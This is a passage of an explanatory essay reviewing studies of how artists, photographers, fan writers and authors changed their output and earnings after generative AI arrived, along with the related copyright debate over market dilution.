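AO3 grew alongside paid publishing and television, so we can't tell from its success what would happen without them. Its readers can also buy novels and watch new series. To show that unpaid art can replace paid art, we would need a case in which paid work disappeared and unpaid work met the same demand.

We also hear most about the communities that succeeded. The non-profit behind AO3 runs a project that rescues stories from other fan archives at risk of closing, and in 2025 it finished importing nine of them. Enthusiasts had built those archives too, but their enthusiasm was not enough to keep them going.

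Cancelled television series come closest to a test of what unpaid communities can replace. When a studio cancels a series, fans can immediately start writing the next season themselves, and some viewers may prefer it to what the studio had planned. But viewers who wanted to watch another season with the same actors still don't get one.

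## How creators responded when AI arrived

Choirs and fan writers have mostly competed with other people. Unpaid creators are less certain to keep posting once software can fill the same site with similar work, or once a company trains AI on what they post. Neither change reduces their income, since they earn nothing from their work. If they cared only about the pleasure of making things, they would have no reason to post less.

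Three studies of picture-sharing websites test this using difference-in-differences, the method behind the opera findings. Suppose illustrators on a site post 1,000 drawings a month before an AI tool appears and 800 afterwards. Some of that fall may have other causes, since people also post less when the weather improves. Over the same months, comic artists, whom the tool hardly affects, go from 1,000 posts to 900. Without the tool, we would have expected about 900 drawings from the illustrators too, so the estimated effect is a fall of 100 from 900, or 11%. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

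### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people share pictures in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics), which anyone can view for free. On 3 October 2022, an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which drew in this style from $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The software was much less useful for comics because it could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

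Kim, Jin and Lee used this difference to estimate the effect of the launch in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026). They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch, and compared the two groups until March 2023. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. Hardly any of these people had switched to AI. Most of the AI pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 a month, compared with one or two for an established illustrator.

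Pixiv is a good place to study unpaid work because few of its members seem to be selling anything. Kim and colleagues called a creator commercial if more than half of their posts linked to a site that sold subscriptions, books or commissions. Only about 2% of illustrators met that definition. The rest clearly responded to AI, with their uploads falling by 9.4%. Some of them probably took commissions they didn't advertise, or hoped to sell their work one day, so this is not a pure sample of unpaid creators, but it is much closer to one than any sample in the file-sharing studies.

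Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3%, but the comparison group makes it hard to tell whether people who earn money are more easily discouraged. The table below, calculated from the study's estimates, shows each group's posting after the launch on a scale where non-commercial comic artists are at 100.

| | Non-commercial | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Comic artists | 100 | 112 |
| Illustrators | 91 | 96 |
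| Illustrators relative to comic artists | −9.4% | −14.3% |

Commercial illustrators kept up their posting better than non-commercial ones. Their estimated loss is larger only because commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch, and the method assumes that commercial illustrators would otherwise have done the same. That assumption may be right if, for example, demand for paid subscriptions was growing across the whole site. If the rise was specific to comics, the 14.3% estimate is too high. The gap between the two estimates is also small enough that it could fairly easily be due to chance. I would not put much weight on it as evidence that paid creators are more sensitive to AI.

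How much people posted before the launch seems to have mattered more. In Pixiv's first six months of AI pictures, the most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. Those in the middle cut theirs by 7 to 10%. Most of the frequent posters behind this decline also had nothing for sale. The least productive half, who had typically posted one picture a month or less, posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they call this speculative.

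The study may underestimate the decline because it includes each creator only up to the month of their last post. An illustrator who last posted in October 2022 is left out after that month instead of being counted as making zero posts in each later month. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the true decline was larger than 10.1%.

### Attention as a reward

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures they like, which saves them to a personal collection. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5 to 32.4% relative to comics. Part of this could be viewers moving from illustrations to comics, whom the comparison would count twice, as a loss to illustrators and a gain to comic artists. Even so, illustrators seem to have lost a lot of attention.

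The fall was also largest where AI pictures were most common. Most drawings on Pixiv are fan art based on a particular game or series, and AI users posted a great many pictures of characters from the video game *Genshin Impact* but almost none from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. For each series, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of new AI illustrations by the monthly number of illustrations before the launch. Their results imply that bookmarks per illustration would fall about 45% further in a series with one AI picture for every two earlier illustrations than in a series with none, and uploads about 7% further. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the weaker link with uploads might be.

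Bookmarks on Pixiv are a step towards selling subscriptions for people who want to earn money, and the reward itself for everyone else, like comments on a fan story. Benkler describes the reward from an activity as the sum of money, pleasure and social reward. For unpaid illustrators, AI reduces only the social reward, because they earn no money from drawing and enjoy it as much as ever.

The response was fairly mild, though. If lost attention explains the whole decline, losing roughly 30% of bookmarks reduced uploads by about 10%. Most illustrators who lost a good part of their audience kept posting. This supports the argument that art does not need payment, at least over six months, but illustrators may need longer than that to accept that the viewers are not coming back.

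The illustrators who faced the most AI competition also changed what they posted. The 15% whose usual descriptive labels were most popular with AI users began to use those labels less. They may not have changed their drawings, since changing a label takes only a second. The 15% who drew the series most popular with AI users spread their work over more series. Drawing new characters takes more effort than relabeling, but this increase was tiny, at about six extra series a month for every hundred illustrators.

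### Photographers who already gave their work away

We can't tell from the Pixiv results whether illustrators objected to the competition or to AI companies learning from artists' work without asking. An earlier event at Unsplash comes close to isolating the second objection. Unsplash is a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, including in advertisements. In August 2020, it released 25,000 nature photographs as a dataset that companies could use to train AI. The photographers were not paid and could not opt out, although they could delete their pictures or close their accounts. Good image generators were about two years away, so nobody was losing viewers to AI yet.

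Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared 8,298 photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures were not. Unsplash had searched for nature pictures that its editors had singled out, and stopped at 25,000. The comparison group is unusually good because everyone in it had at least one picture that met the same conditions but fell after the cut-off.

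The photographers in the dataset had been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month. After the release they uploaded about 1.1 fewer a month than the comparison group's behaviour would predict, a cut of nearly 40%. People with one picture in the dataset cut back by 22%, and people with several by 45%, which makes it more likely that the dataset was the cause. By May 2023, only about 4.5% of the photographers in the dataset had closed their accounts, compared with about 3.8% of the others.

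The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Photographers in the dataset had posted more than twice as many pictures as the comparison group, because having more pictures on the site made it more likely that one would be included. Peukert and colleagues mainly measured the change in the number of pictures. If interest in Unsplash faded and everyone posted 30% less, someone who used to post three pictures a month would post 0.9 fewer, while someone who used to post one would post 0.3 fewer. The calculation would wrongly attribute the 0.6-picture difference to the dataset. An analysis using percentages gave broadly similar results, but they were sensitive to the most active photographers. An effect somewhat below 40% would not be surprising.

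Professionals seem to have reacted more strongly than amateurs. Photographers who advertised on their profiles that they were available for hire cut back by about 1.6 pictures a month, and those who did not by about 0.7. Classifying photographers by equipment instead gave cuts of about 1.2 and 0.7, but this test is loose because it counted anyone who owned a Canon or Nikon camera as a professional, and plenty of hobbyists own one. The more important finding for the question of unpaid work is that amateurs cut back at all.

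This is puzzling at first, since the photographers had already agreed to let any company use their pictures for free. Their online comments give some idea of their reasons. Many thought Unsplash was exploiting them to win business from large companies, and one called the release "predatory". Others didn't mind, and one self-described semi-hobbyist still thought giving pictures away was a great way to publish them. The complaints resemble those of the fan writers who were happy to write for each other but not for FanLib. Giving a picture to whoever needs it may feel different from contributing to a commercial product, even if the licence allows both.

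Some photographers may have feared the competition before it arrived, so resentment is probably not the whole explanation. The cut was about a third until August 2022, when the first powerful image generator that people could run on their own computers came out, and about half afterward. Many amateurs may also have posted in the hope of paid work, like the music graduate in the chorus, and photographers with that hope have more to fear from AI than those without it.

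### A generator on the artists' own site

DeviantArt, one of the largest art-sharing sites, gave its members both reasons to object on 11 November 2022, when it launched an image generator called DreamUp and by default let their artworks be used for AI training. After two days of protest, it changed the default to exclude artworks unless the artist opted in. Some artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting.

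Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed artists who didn't use AI until December 2023. The study compared 4,388 digital artists, whose dragons and sea monsters a generator can easily imitate, with 559 craft artists who photograph handmade jewellery, dolls and woodwork. Digital artists posted 21% fewer works after the launch, relative to the craft artists. This is the highest of the study's six estimates, which range from 10 to 21%, and some of the lower ones could be due to chance. However, all six are probably too low, because the study could not include artists who had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data.

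These artists were not typical members, since the site's editors had featured work by every one of them. DeviantArt also offers several ways to earn money, from commissions to high-resolution downloads. The 21% figure is therefore better evidence about successful artists than about hobbyists. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that studies of popular creators may overstate the average response.

Established artists who used AI posted 55 to 60% more than before. They made up only about one in nine artists, and they might have posted more even without AI.

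Unlike Kim and colleagues, Lin found no clear loss of attention. Views and downloads per work held up, and the evidence on likes was mixed. One possible reason for the difference is that the digital artists in Lin's study averaged about 6,600 followers, many of whom presumably looked for their work by name. AI pictures can much more easily crowd out an unknown illustrator whom viewers find by searching for a character. If attention did hold up, the DeviantArt artists posted less for some other reason. Lin suggests that they worried about AI copying them in future, or were frustrated that it had been trained on their work.

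Evidence from two Chinese art sites also suggests that artists react to how a site treats them. Huang, Fu and Ghose found in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that creators became less active on Lofter after it introduced an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The ban didn't stop people using AI elsewhere, so it can hardly have changed the artists' commercial prospects. The artists may have liked the site's support, or just liked not having to compete with AI pictures there.

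The size of these effects is unclear. According to a talk by Fu, as summarised by the marketing research institute MSI, the fall on Lofter was more than 15% and the rise on Graffiti Kingdom was temporary. Lin cites an early draft of the same research, in which the fall was 40 to 50% and continued even after Lofter removed the generator. These estimates are too far apart to rely on either. *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, NYU Stern, lists being replaced, the low quality of AI work and copyright infringement as the creators' main concerns.

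### Where the missing pictures went

Each of these figures measures publication on a single website. A photographer who uploads fewer pictures to Unsplash may be taking fewer, keeping them on a hard drive or posting them somewhere else. To help distinguish these possibilities, the Unsplash and DeviantArt studies both tested whether the same people also posted less on Instagram.

Posting on Instagram did not fall significantly in either study. Among 1,467 DeviantArt artists with professional or business accounts on Instagram, digital artists posted about 24% less on DeviantArt and 6% less on Instagram, relative to craft artists. The true change on Instagram could plausibly be anywhere from an 18% fall to an 8% rise. Among 1,084 Unsplash photographers, the estimated change on Instagram was almost exactly zero.

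Lin concludes that artists were making as much as before but showing less of it on DeviantArt. This is plausible, because someone who had lost interest in drawing would probably have posted less everywhere. But it isn't proven, because neither study measured the work that people kept to themselves. An artist who used to make ten pictures a month and post four on Instagram could make seven and still post four.

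The missing uploads don't seem to have gone to Instagram either, since posting there did not clearly rise. For Unsplash, though, this evidence is weak, because the photographers most likely to have moved were also the most likely to be left out of the study. Peukert and colleagues could see only each person's 20 most recent Instagram posts, and they excluded anyone whose visible posts all came after the dataset's release. A photographer who gave up on Unsplash and began posting on Instagram every week would soon have filled those 20 posts and been excluded.

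Some of the photographers' work may have gone behind a paywall. In October 2022, Unsplash started a subscription service that pays contributors and forbids using their pictures to train AI. Photographers with pictures in the 2020 dataset were three times as likely as the comparison group to contribute to the service, though they had been more active from the start, which might explain part of the difference. Any who did move their pictures there went from unpaid to paid work because of AI, the opposite of what people usually fear.

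If photographers publish their pictures on Instagram instead of Unsplash, the public can do less with them, even if the number of pictures made and published stays the same. A teacher can put a photograph from Unsplash on a worksheet without asking anyone. If the photograph were on Instagram instead, the teacher could look at it but would normally need permission to copy it.

The studies disagree about whether the best work declined more than the rest. On Unsplash, uploads that the editors singled out fell by about 60%, much more than uploads in general. On DeviantArt, good work seems to have declined no more than the rest. Lin compared the likes and comments that artists' works received on Instagram. Works the artists also posted on DeviantArt had always done slightly better than those they kept off it, and this gap did not change after the launch. The better artists also did not cut back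 more than the others.

### Old models and new ones

The Pixiv data stop in March 2023, the Unsplash data in May 2023 and the DeviantArt data in December 2023. Even the research on Lofter, published in 2026, is about a generator the site launched in March 2023. Image models were far weaker then, and Pixiv's users could still catch people passing off AI pictures as their own by looking for characters with six fingers.

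Models have since become much better at keeping a character consistent from one picture to the next, so comic artists have probably lost much of the protection they had in 2022. A researcher who repeated the Pixiv study today might find little difference between illustrators and comic artists, because AI now competes with both.

It is hard to say whether creators would respond more strongly now. Better AI pictures presumably take more attention away from human artists, and the early results suggest that artists upload less when they get fewer bookmarks. But many of those who objected most have probably already left, and those who joined later knew the site had AI pictures.

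Instagram has also become a less obvious refuge for artists. In October 2026 its owner, Meta, proposed new terms that would have let it scrape (automatically copy) the websites of people with business accounts. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that, after protests from publishers and politicians, Meta first delayed the change and then suspended it indefinitely on 5 November. The suspension gave artists on Instagram little protection because, as *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) reports, Meta could already train AI on ordinary users' public posts. Meta said the new terms were meant to help it collect accurate information about products for sale.

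Some artists left Instagram and Facebook. CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) draws on interviews with more than a dozen artists. Some had stopped posting for a while, and others had moved to services such as Patreon and Substack, where creators can charge their followers. Megan Wimberley, who founded an association of cowgirl artists in Oklahoma, was deleting all her Meta accounts. A representative of an American artists' guild told CNN that many artists had begun deleting their accounts, though many of the farewell messages cited Meta's politics.

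A Chinese account of the same interviews, 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), describes two cases in more detail. Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted the studio's Facebook pages and most of its Instagram posts, and said it was a relief. Andrew Scott, a New York artist, wrote to someone who was posting AI videos of paintings based on his work. One of the videos had 50 million views. The imitator admitted copying Scott's work, unfollowed him and kept posting the videos.

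These reports show that withdrawal is still happening, but not how common it is. Reporters writing about artists leaving Instagram look for those who have left, so the artists who kept posting don't get covered. Most of the artists in the reports also sell their work, which makes them more like the illustrator with clients than the nurse. Artists can also leave Instagram without giving up art. A watercolourist who moves to Patreon still paints and publishes, and may earn more, but far fewer people will come across the paintings by accident.

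### Fan writers who lock their stories

Fan writers had a similar shock in the spring of 2025, when someone copied about 12.6 million publicly visible works from AO3 and posted them as a dataset on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The non-profit that runs AO3 demanded the dataset's removal, and Hugging Face blocked access to it.

For writers, the scraping was closer to what happened on Unsplash than on Pixiv. They had given their stories away, and a stranger had repackaged them for a purpose most of the writers had never considered. Unlike the photographers, writers on AO3 could lock their stories so that only people with an account could read them, and many did so after the scraping.

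Locking a story has little effect on the first two measures of supply, because the writer has still written it and AO3 still counts it. The site's total kept growing, so there was no sign of a mass departure, although many individual writers could have left without the total falling. Keen readers also lose little, since an account is free.

Casual readers lose more, because a search engine will no longer lead them to the story. The writer also loses their visits and any kudos they would have left, which matters to someone who writes for attention. Locking a story doesn't guarantee that it won't be scraped, since a scraper can open an account too. Some writers evidently accept a smaller audience in exchange for a little control. They are still unpaid and may be writing just as much, but strangers who would enjoy their stories are now less likely to find them.

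## More works, and what happens to the human ones

When illustrators and photographers post less, the public may still get more pictures, because newcomers using AI can more than fill the gap. To see whether people are better off, researchers have to look at what everyone in a market released, what buyers chose, and how work made without AI fared. They have done this for e-books and stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses license for articles and advertisements.

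### Three times as many books

Amazon gained about 100,000 English-language e-books a month in 2020 and 2021, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. The growth was uneven across genres. The busiest month of 2025 brought nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, but only about 30% more new books in literature and fiction.

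The May 2026 version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* checked 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books for AI-written text, using software from a company called Pangram. It counted a book as containing AI unless the software classified the whole preview as human-written. The share of books counted this way was close to zero for books from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

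These figures are believable for two reasons. Hardly anyone could have written a book with AI in 2021, so the near-zero share for those years means the software rarely flags human writing as AI. The figures also fit the growth in releases. If monthly releases rose from 110,000 books in 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, and AI accounted for all the growth, then 190,000 of the 300,000 books, or 63%, would involve AI.

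The software may still miss some AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. An author could also write the opening without AI and generate the rest. A flagged preview doesn't show how much of the book a person wrote.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured use by counting the ratings readers had left by April 2026 and projecting how many each book would have six years after release. Books with AI-generated content got about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. So as AI books multiplied, the average new book had fewer readers.

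Readers can have more good books to choose from even when the average book gets worse. If 1,000 books come out one month and 3,000 the next, the average can drop while the 500th-best book improves, since there are more candidates for 500th place. This is roughly what happened. The 200 most-used new books in each category each month did about as well as before, but those ranked below them did better, so readers got more books of middling appeal.

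### What the extra books are worth

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Nobody observes the first amount, so Reimers and Waldfogel inferred how much readers like each book from how often they choose it. They compared the surplus from all of a year's new books with the surplus from only the ones written without AI.

Their model, called a nested logit, needs a number σ between 0 and 1 for how easily one book replaces another. If σ is close to 1, a new book mostly takes readers from other books, so it adds little. If σ is 0, a new book competes with other books no more than with everything else people might do. Let a be the share of reading that goes to AI books. As long as books are a small part of everything people could choose, adding the AI books multiplies surplus by about

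(1 − a)^−(1 − σ)

The number of AI books doesn't appear in this formula. A million books that nobody opens add nothing.

| AI books' share of use | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.443 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 68% | 47% | 19% |

Using σ = 0.443 from their earlier research, they estimated gains of 0.4% for books released in 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The first row of the table nearly reproduces the 2025 estimate and their results for the other values of σ. That implies AI books were more than half of 2025 releases but received only about 12% of the use.

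Even a 7% gain may be an overestimate. The calculation assumes that without AI, the AI books would not exist and nothing else would change, but some of their authors would have written a book anyway, possibly a better one. In the model, an extra book can never leave readers worse off, whereas 2,700 imitations could make a good detective novel much harder to find. The model also counts every choice as a benefit, even if the book disappoints the reader. AI books had lower average ratings, at 4.22 stars against 4.46.

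The estimate has also changed between versions. In the January version, AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of an intermediate version, puts the gain at about 10% if releases stay at triple their old level. The latest version describes the gain only as modest. The versions make different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a small gain for readers now looks much more likely than a large one.

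### Established authors kept writing

To see whether the newcomers pushed out existing authors, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,000 books released in eight small categories, such as women sleuths and world history, between 2008 and 2025. After allowing for career stage, authors who debuted before 2023 released at least as many books as before, and from 2024 they released more. According to the latest version of the paper, their output of books written without AI held steady.

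These authors also used AI much less, in about 10% of their books, compared with more than 40% for authors who started in 2023 or later. Less successful authors were more likely to use AI, which explains much of why AI books did worse than human ones. When the same author wrote both kinds, the gap was only 35 to 40% as large.

As in Waldfogel's music research, there was no unaffected group to compare with, because AI reached all authors at about the same time. We therefore can't rule out that established authors would have published even more without it. The total could also have stayed steady even if many authors gave up, as long as others published faster.

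Steady output doesn't show what happened to income, which Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) could study using sales data in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They analysed the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the novels to daily sales from a large publisher's records. They left out books that hardly sold.

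Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the novels and 12% of sales. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the spring of 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut. None of the AI books came with a disclosure that AI was used.

Most AI novels sell few copies, but they can still make money because they cost almost nothing to write. An author using the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romances in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 each. For a person who spent six months writing a book, 250 sales would be a very poor return.

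Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of novels selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold, but the data include only books released since January 2023. The first quarter therefore covers three months of releases, while the last covers more than three years' worth. Even at a constant pace of publishing, the number of available books would have grown about 13-fold. Older books also tend to sell less, which lowers average sales per book.

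A better comparison uses each book's sales up to 90 days after release. By this measure, novels with no detected AI earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and revenue per book for these novels rose by 35%. This fits the idea that AI novels are taking sales from human ones, but it rests on eight genres, and a change in readers' tastes could also have produced the pattern. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, even though AI novels were already spreading. If the best-selling authors moved to traditional publishers or started using AI, average revenue for the rest would fall even if no author lost sales.

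If AI did cause the fall, the two book studies can still both be right, because authors can earn less from each book and keep writing, as musicians did after Napster. A typical writer who started in 2019 may have readers, half-finished series and a day job, and won't necessarily stop because a launch earns 20% less. Such a writer may stop after several bad years, but neither study covers enough time to tell.

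### Pictures of tennis balls

The evidence from stock images is less comforting for human creators. In December 2022, a large stock-image site announced that it would accept AI images as long as artists labelled them, but it still banned AI images of real brands because of legal concerns. AI images could therefore compete with photographs of generic objects, such as tennis balls, but not of branded ones, such as Starbucks cups.

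In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used the brand pictures as a comparison group. They followed 1,841 search terms, which returned about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. The labels are probably more reliable than a detector, because artists who lied could lose their accounts. Every image cost buyers the same, so AI images had no price advantage.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the newest estimates. The table applies them to a market where each figure would have been 100 without AI.

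| | Without AI | With AI allowed | Non-AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 100 | 236 | 85 |
| Active artists | 100 | 147 | 71 |
| Sales | 100 | 182 | 72 |

Publication and use both rose a lot, but fewer people made images without AI, and sales of those images fell. In this example, AI images account for 110 of the 182 sales, or about 60%. AI's share of the whole site is lower, because these figures are averages across search terms and AI grew most in small markets. In Goldberg and Lam's earlier data, about 36% of new images were AI images.

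The fall from 100 to 71 non-AI artists includes anyone who switched entirely to AI, so it doesn't mean that 29 people stopped making pictures. The comparison may also exaggerate the losses, because it counts twice any photographer who gave up on tennis balls and photographed Starbucks cups instead. Goldberg and Lam tried other ways of matching the groups and got largely consistent results.

Artists also began posting less before the competition arrived. The site took about six months to put the new policy into practice, and in that time artists posted about 14% fewer non-AI images than expected from the comparison group. Some probably expected lower sales, while others may have disliked the decision, like the artists who left DeviantArt.

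Buyers seem to have benefited. New images scored about 10% higher after AI arrived, according to a model trained to predict which images would sell. Scores for non-AI images rose by 2%, which Goldberg takes as a sign that the artists who left were the weaker ones.

### Why books and images might differ

People who need a picture of a tennis ball search for "tennis ball" and rarely care who took it, just as nobody asks for background music by name. Novel readers often search for an author they already like or the next book in a series. A newcomer using AI can therefore compete for stock image buyers immediately, but has to build a following before readers will search for their novels in this way.

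It is also easier to generate one convincing picture, which AI could often do by 2023, than a novel that stays coherent for 300 pages. If this is the main reason, books are just a few years behind, and human novelists may soon lose readers as quickly as photographers lost buyers. The gap in use between AI and other books shrank between 2023 and 2025, which is some evidence for this.

Books also take longer to make. A discouraged photographer can stop uploading tomorrow, but a novel published in 2025 may reflect a decision its author made in 2023.

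Part of the difference may come from the research methods. The image study could estimate how many pictures people would have posted without AI, but the book studies couldn't make that estimate for novels. If human authors would have published about 18% more books without AI, their steady output would hide a loss as large as the one in images.

### What happened to earnings and jobs

Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little evidence that AI had reduced American artists' earnings by 2023. He compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he reports scores of 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. If AI were cutting pay,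 composers' earnings should have fallen relative to dancers', but they didn't. In some estimates, though, the more exposed occupations added jobs more slowly in 2023.

This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse, but it could miss several kinds of harm. The data stop in 2024. The scores concern language models, while an illustrator's main competitor is an image generator. People who leave the arts for another job drop out of the figures, so average earnings can hold up because the lowest earners have left. Exposed artists also worked longer hours through 2024, while the small rise in their earnings partly faded, so some may have earned less per hour. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Makridis saying that the margins of error were high and that these are early days.

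Newer job counts look much worse. American creative industries have lost over 200,000 jobs in four years, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of its jobs, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Live entertainment gained jobs over the same period.

Politano treats that contrast as perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence, since AI can make a video but can't give a concert. The contrast is suggestive, but other changes also hurt film and television without hurting live performance. Viewers have moved from television to social media, studios have merged, and production has gone abroad. Newspapers and magazines were cutting jobs long before ChatGPT. These job counts also include accountants and drivers, and they generally miss freelancers, who may be the easiest to replace without an announced layoff.

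The two sets of findings are fairly easy to reconcile. If audiences watch AI videos instead of television dramas, actors and animators both lose work. Makridis's method compares exposed artists with less exposed ones, so it would not detect a loss that hit both equally. Politano's totals would include that loss, along with losses from every other cause of the industry's decline. Neither gives a good estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

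Many illustrators and other artists say in surveys and interviews that they have lost work to AI. Some are surely right, especially those whose clients told them so. But a client who stops calling rarely explains why, and people who have lost work have more reason to answer a survey about AI. Such surveys are good for learning which kinds of work are disappearing, but they don't reliably measure how much. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year interviewing authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists, and came away asking whether paid creative work has a future.

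### The market dilution argument

Judges are now considering some of the same evidence. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one of the four factors courts weigh is the effect on the market for the original work. Courts normally ask whether the copy replaces the original. For example, someone who can read a whole novel free on a website may not buy it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a group of authors sued Meta for training AI on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria suggested a broader harm, called market dilution. A company copies books to train a model, people use it to produce huge numbers of competing books, and human authors sell fewer copies even if no AI book resembles theirs. They then have less reason to write, the result copyright exists to prevent.

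Meta won anyway, because the authors had almost no evidence of such harm. Chhabria wrote that they "made the wrong arguments" and that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*. He predicted that in other cases dilution would often let authors "decisively win the fourth factor" (quoted in Mass Law Blog).

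The argument's legal standing is still weak. It relies on a 2025 US Copyright Office report and on remarks by Chhabria that his decision did not depend on, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). Another California judge rejected this theory of harm in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A federal appeals court rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence on 29 September 2026, according to Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). But that case is very different from one about large numbers of new novels entering the market, because Ross had used a direct competitor's legal material to build its own research tool.

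The next test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, in which the plaintiffs argue dilution. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) counts 55 outside groups and individuals that have filed briefs, besides her own organisation, Authors Alliance. Authors Alliance represents authors but opposes the dilution theory, partly on the grounds that courts could not confine it to AI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, argues that the harm to authors' markets does count.

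*Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the main objection in the title of its first part, "Competition Is Not Infringement". Cheap cameras took work from portrait painters, and nobody thinks the painters should have been able to sue. Supporters reply that AI companies copy books, whereas camera makers did not have to copy paintings. On this view, the copying breaks the law, and the lost sales only help to decide whether it was fair.

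Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, wrote their paper partly to supply the evidence missing in *Kadrey*. Their data support the claim that AI books compete with human ones, and give some reason to think AI books lower human authors' income. The stock-image results support both points more strongly.

The last step of the argument, from lower income to fewer works, fits the evidence for images but not for books. Non-AI images fell by 15%, but established authors' output of non-AI books did not fall. This is consistent with the incentive theory of copyright, since many authors either earn well above what a book costs them to write or were never writing for the money. A court might decide that lost income is enough to count as harm, but lost income alone doesn't show that the public will have fewer books.

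The studies also don't show that training on the plaintiffs' books caused the flood. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might have produced nearly as many romances. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that rare phrases shared with existing books covered 45% of the text of the 50 best-selling AI novels and 38% of the text of the 50 best-selling human ones. But this doesn't show that the phrases came from any particular author's book, or that the novels sold because of them.

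A famous plaintiff may also have lost very little. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, whose readers presumably want books by them in particular. Little-known writers of formulaic romances are the most likely to lose sales.

### Where skilled creators come from

A bigger danger to the supply of human work is that fewer people may become experts, though this could take decades to appear. Many creators learn through routine commercial work. An illustrator draws cereal boxes, a composer writes music for advertisements, and a future film editor spends years sorting other people's footage. AI can do a growing share of this work, and employers may stop paying beginners to do it.

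Suppose 100 beginners get paid work in a field each year. Twenty of them become highly skilled after ten years and then work for another twenty years, so the field has 400 skilled people at any time. If AI cuts the number of beginners to 50, the number of skilled people stays at 400 for the first ten years, then falls by ten a year until it reaches 200 thirty years after the change. A count taken after four years, which is about how long capable generators have existed, would show no change.

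There is little direct evidence so far. Among American workers in general, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in jobs exposed to AI fell significantly only for people aged 22 to 25. We would expect this pattern if employers were replacing beginners first, but it isn't specific to the arts. Politano's figures don't separate junior jobs from senior ones. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) describes a simulated future in which AI does the cheap work, a few experts keep the most demanding work, and creators of middling skill disappear. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not whether it has begun.

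The stock-image study may contain an early sign of beginners leaving before they can improve. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg remarks that the good artists stayed and the bad ones left, as competition is supposed to ensure. But many good photographers were once bad ones who kept making small sales. If the artists who left were mostly beginners, the site raised its current quality partly by losing some of the people who would have improved. The study doesn't report how experienced the departing artists were.

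New authors are publishing books in large numbers, but it is less clear whether they are learning to write. Reimers and Waldfogel found no clear sign that an author's AI books did better as the author made more of them. AI books did improve from year to year, but apparently because the software improved.

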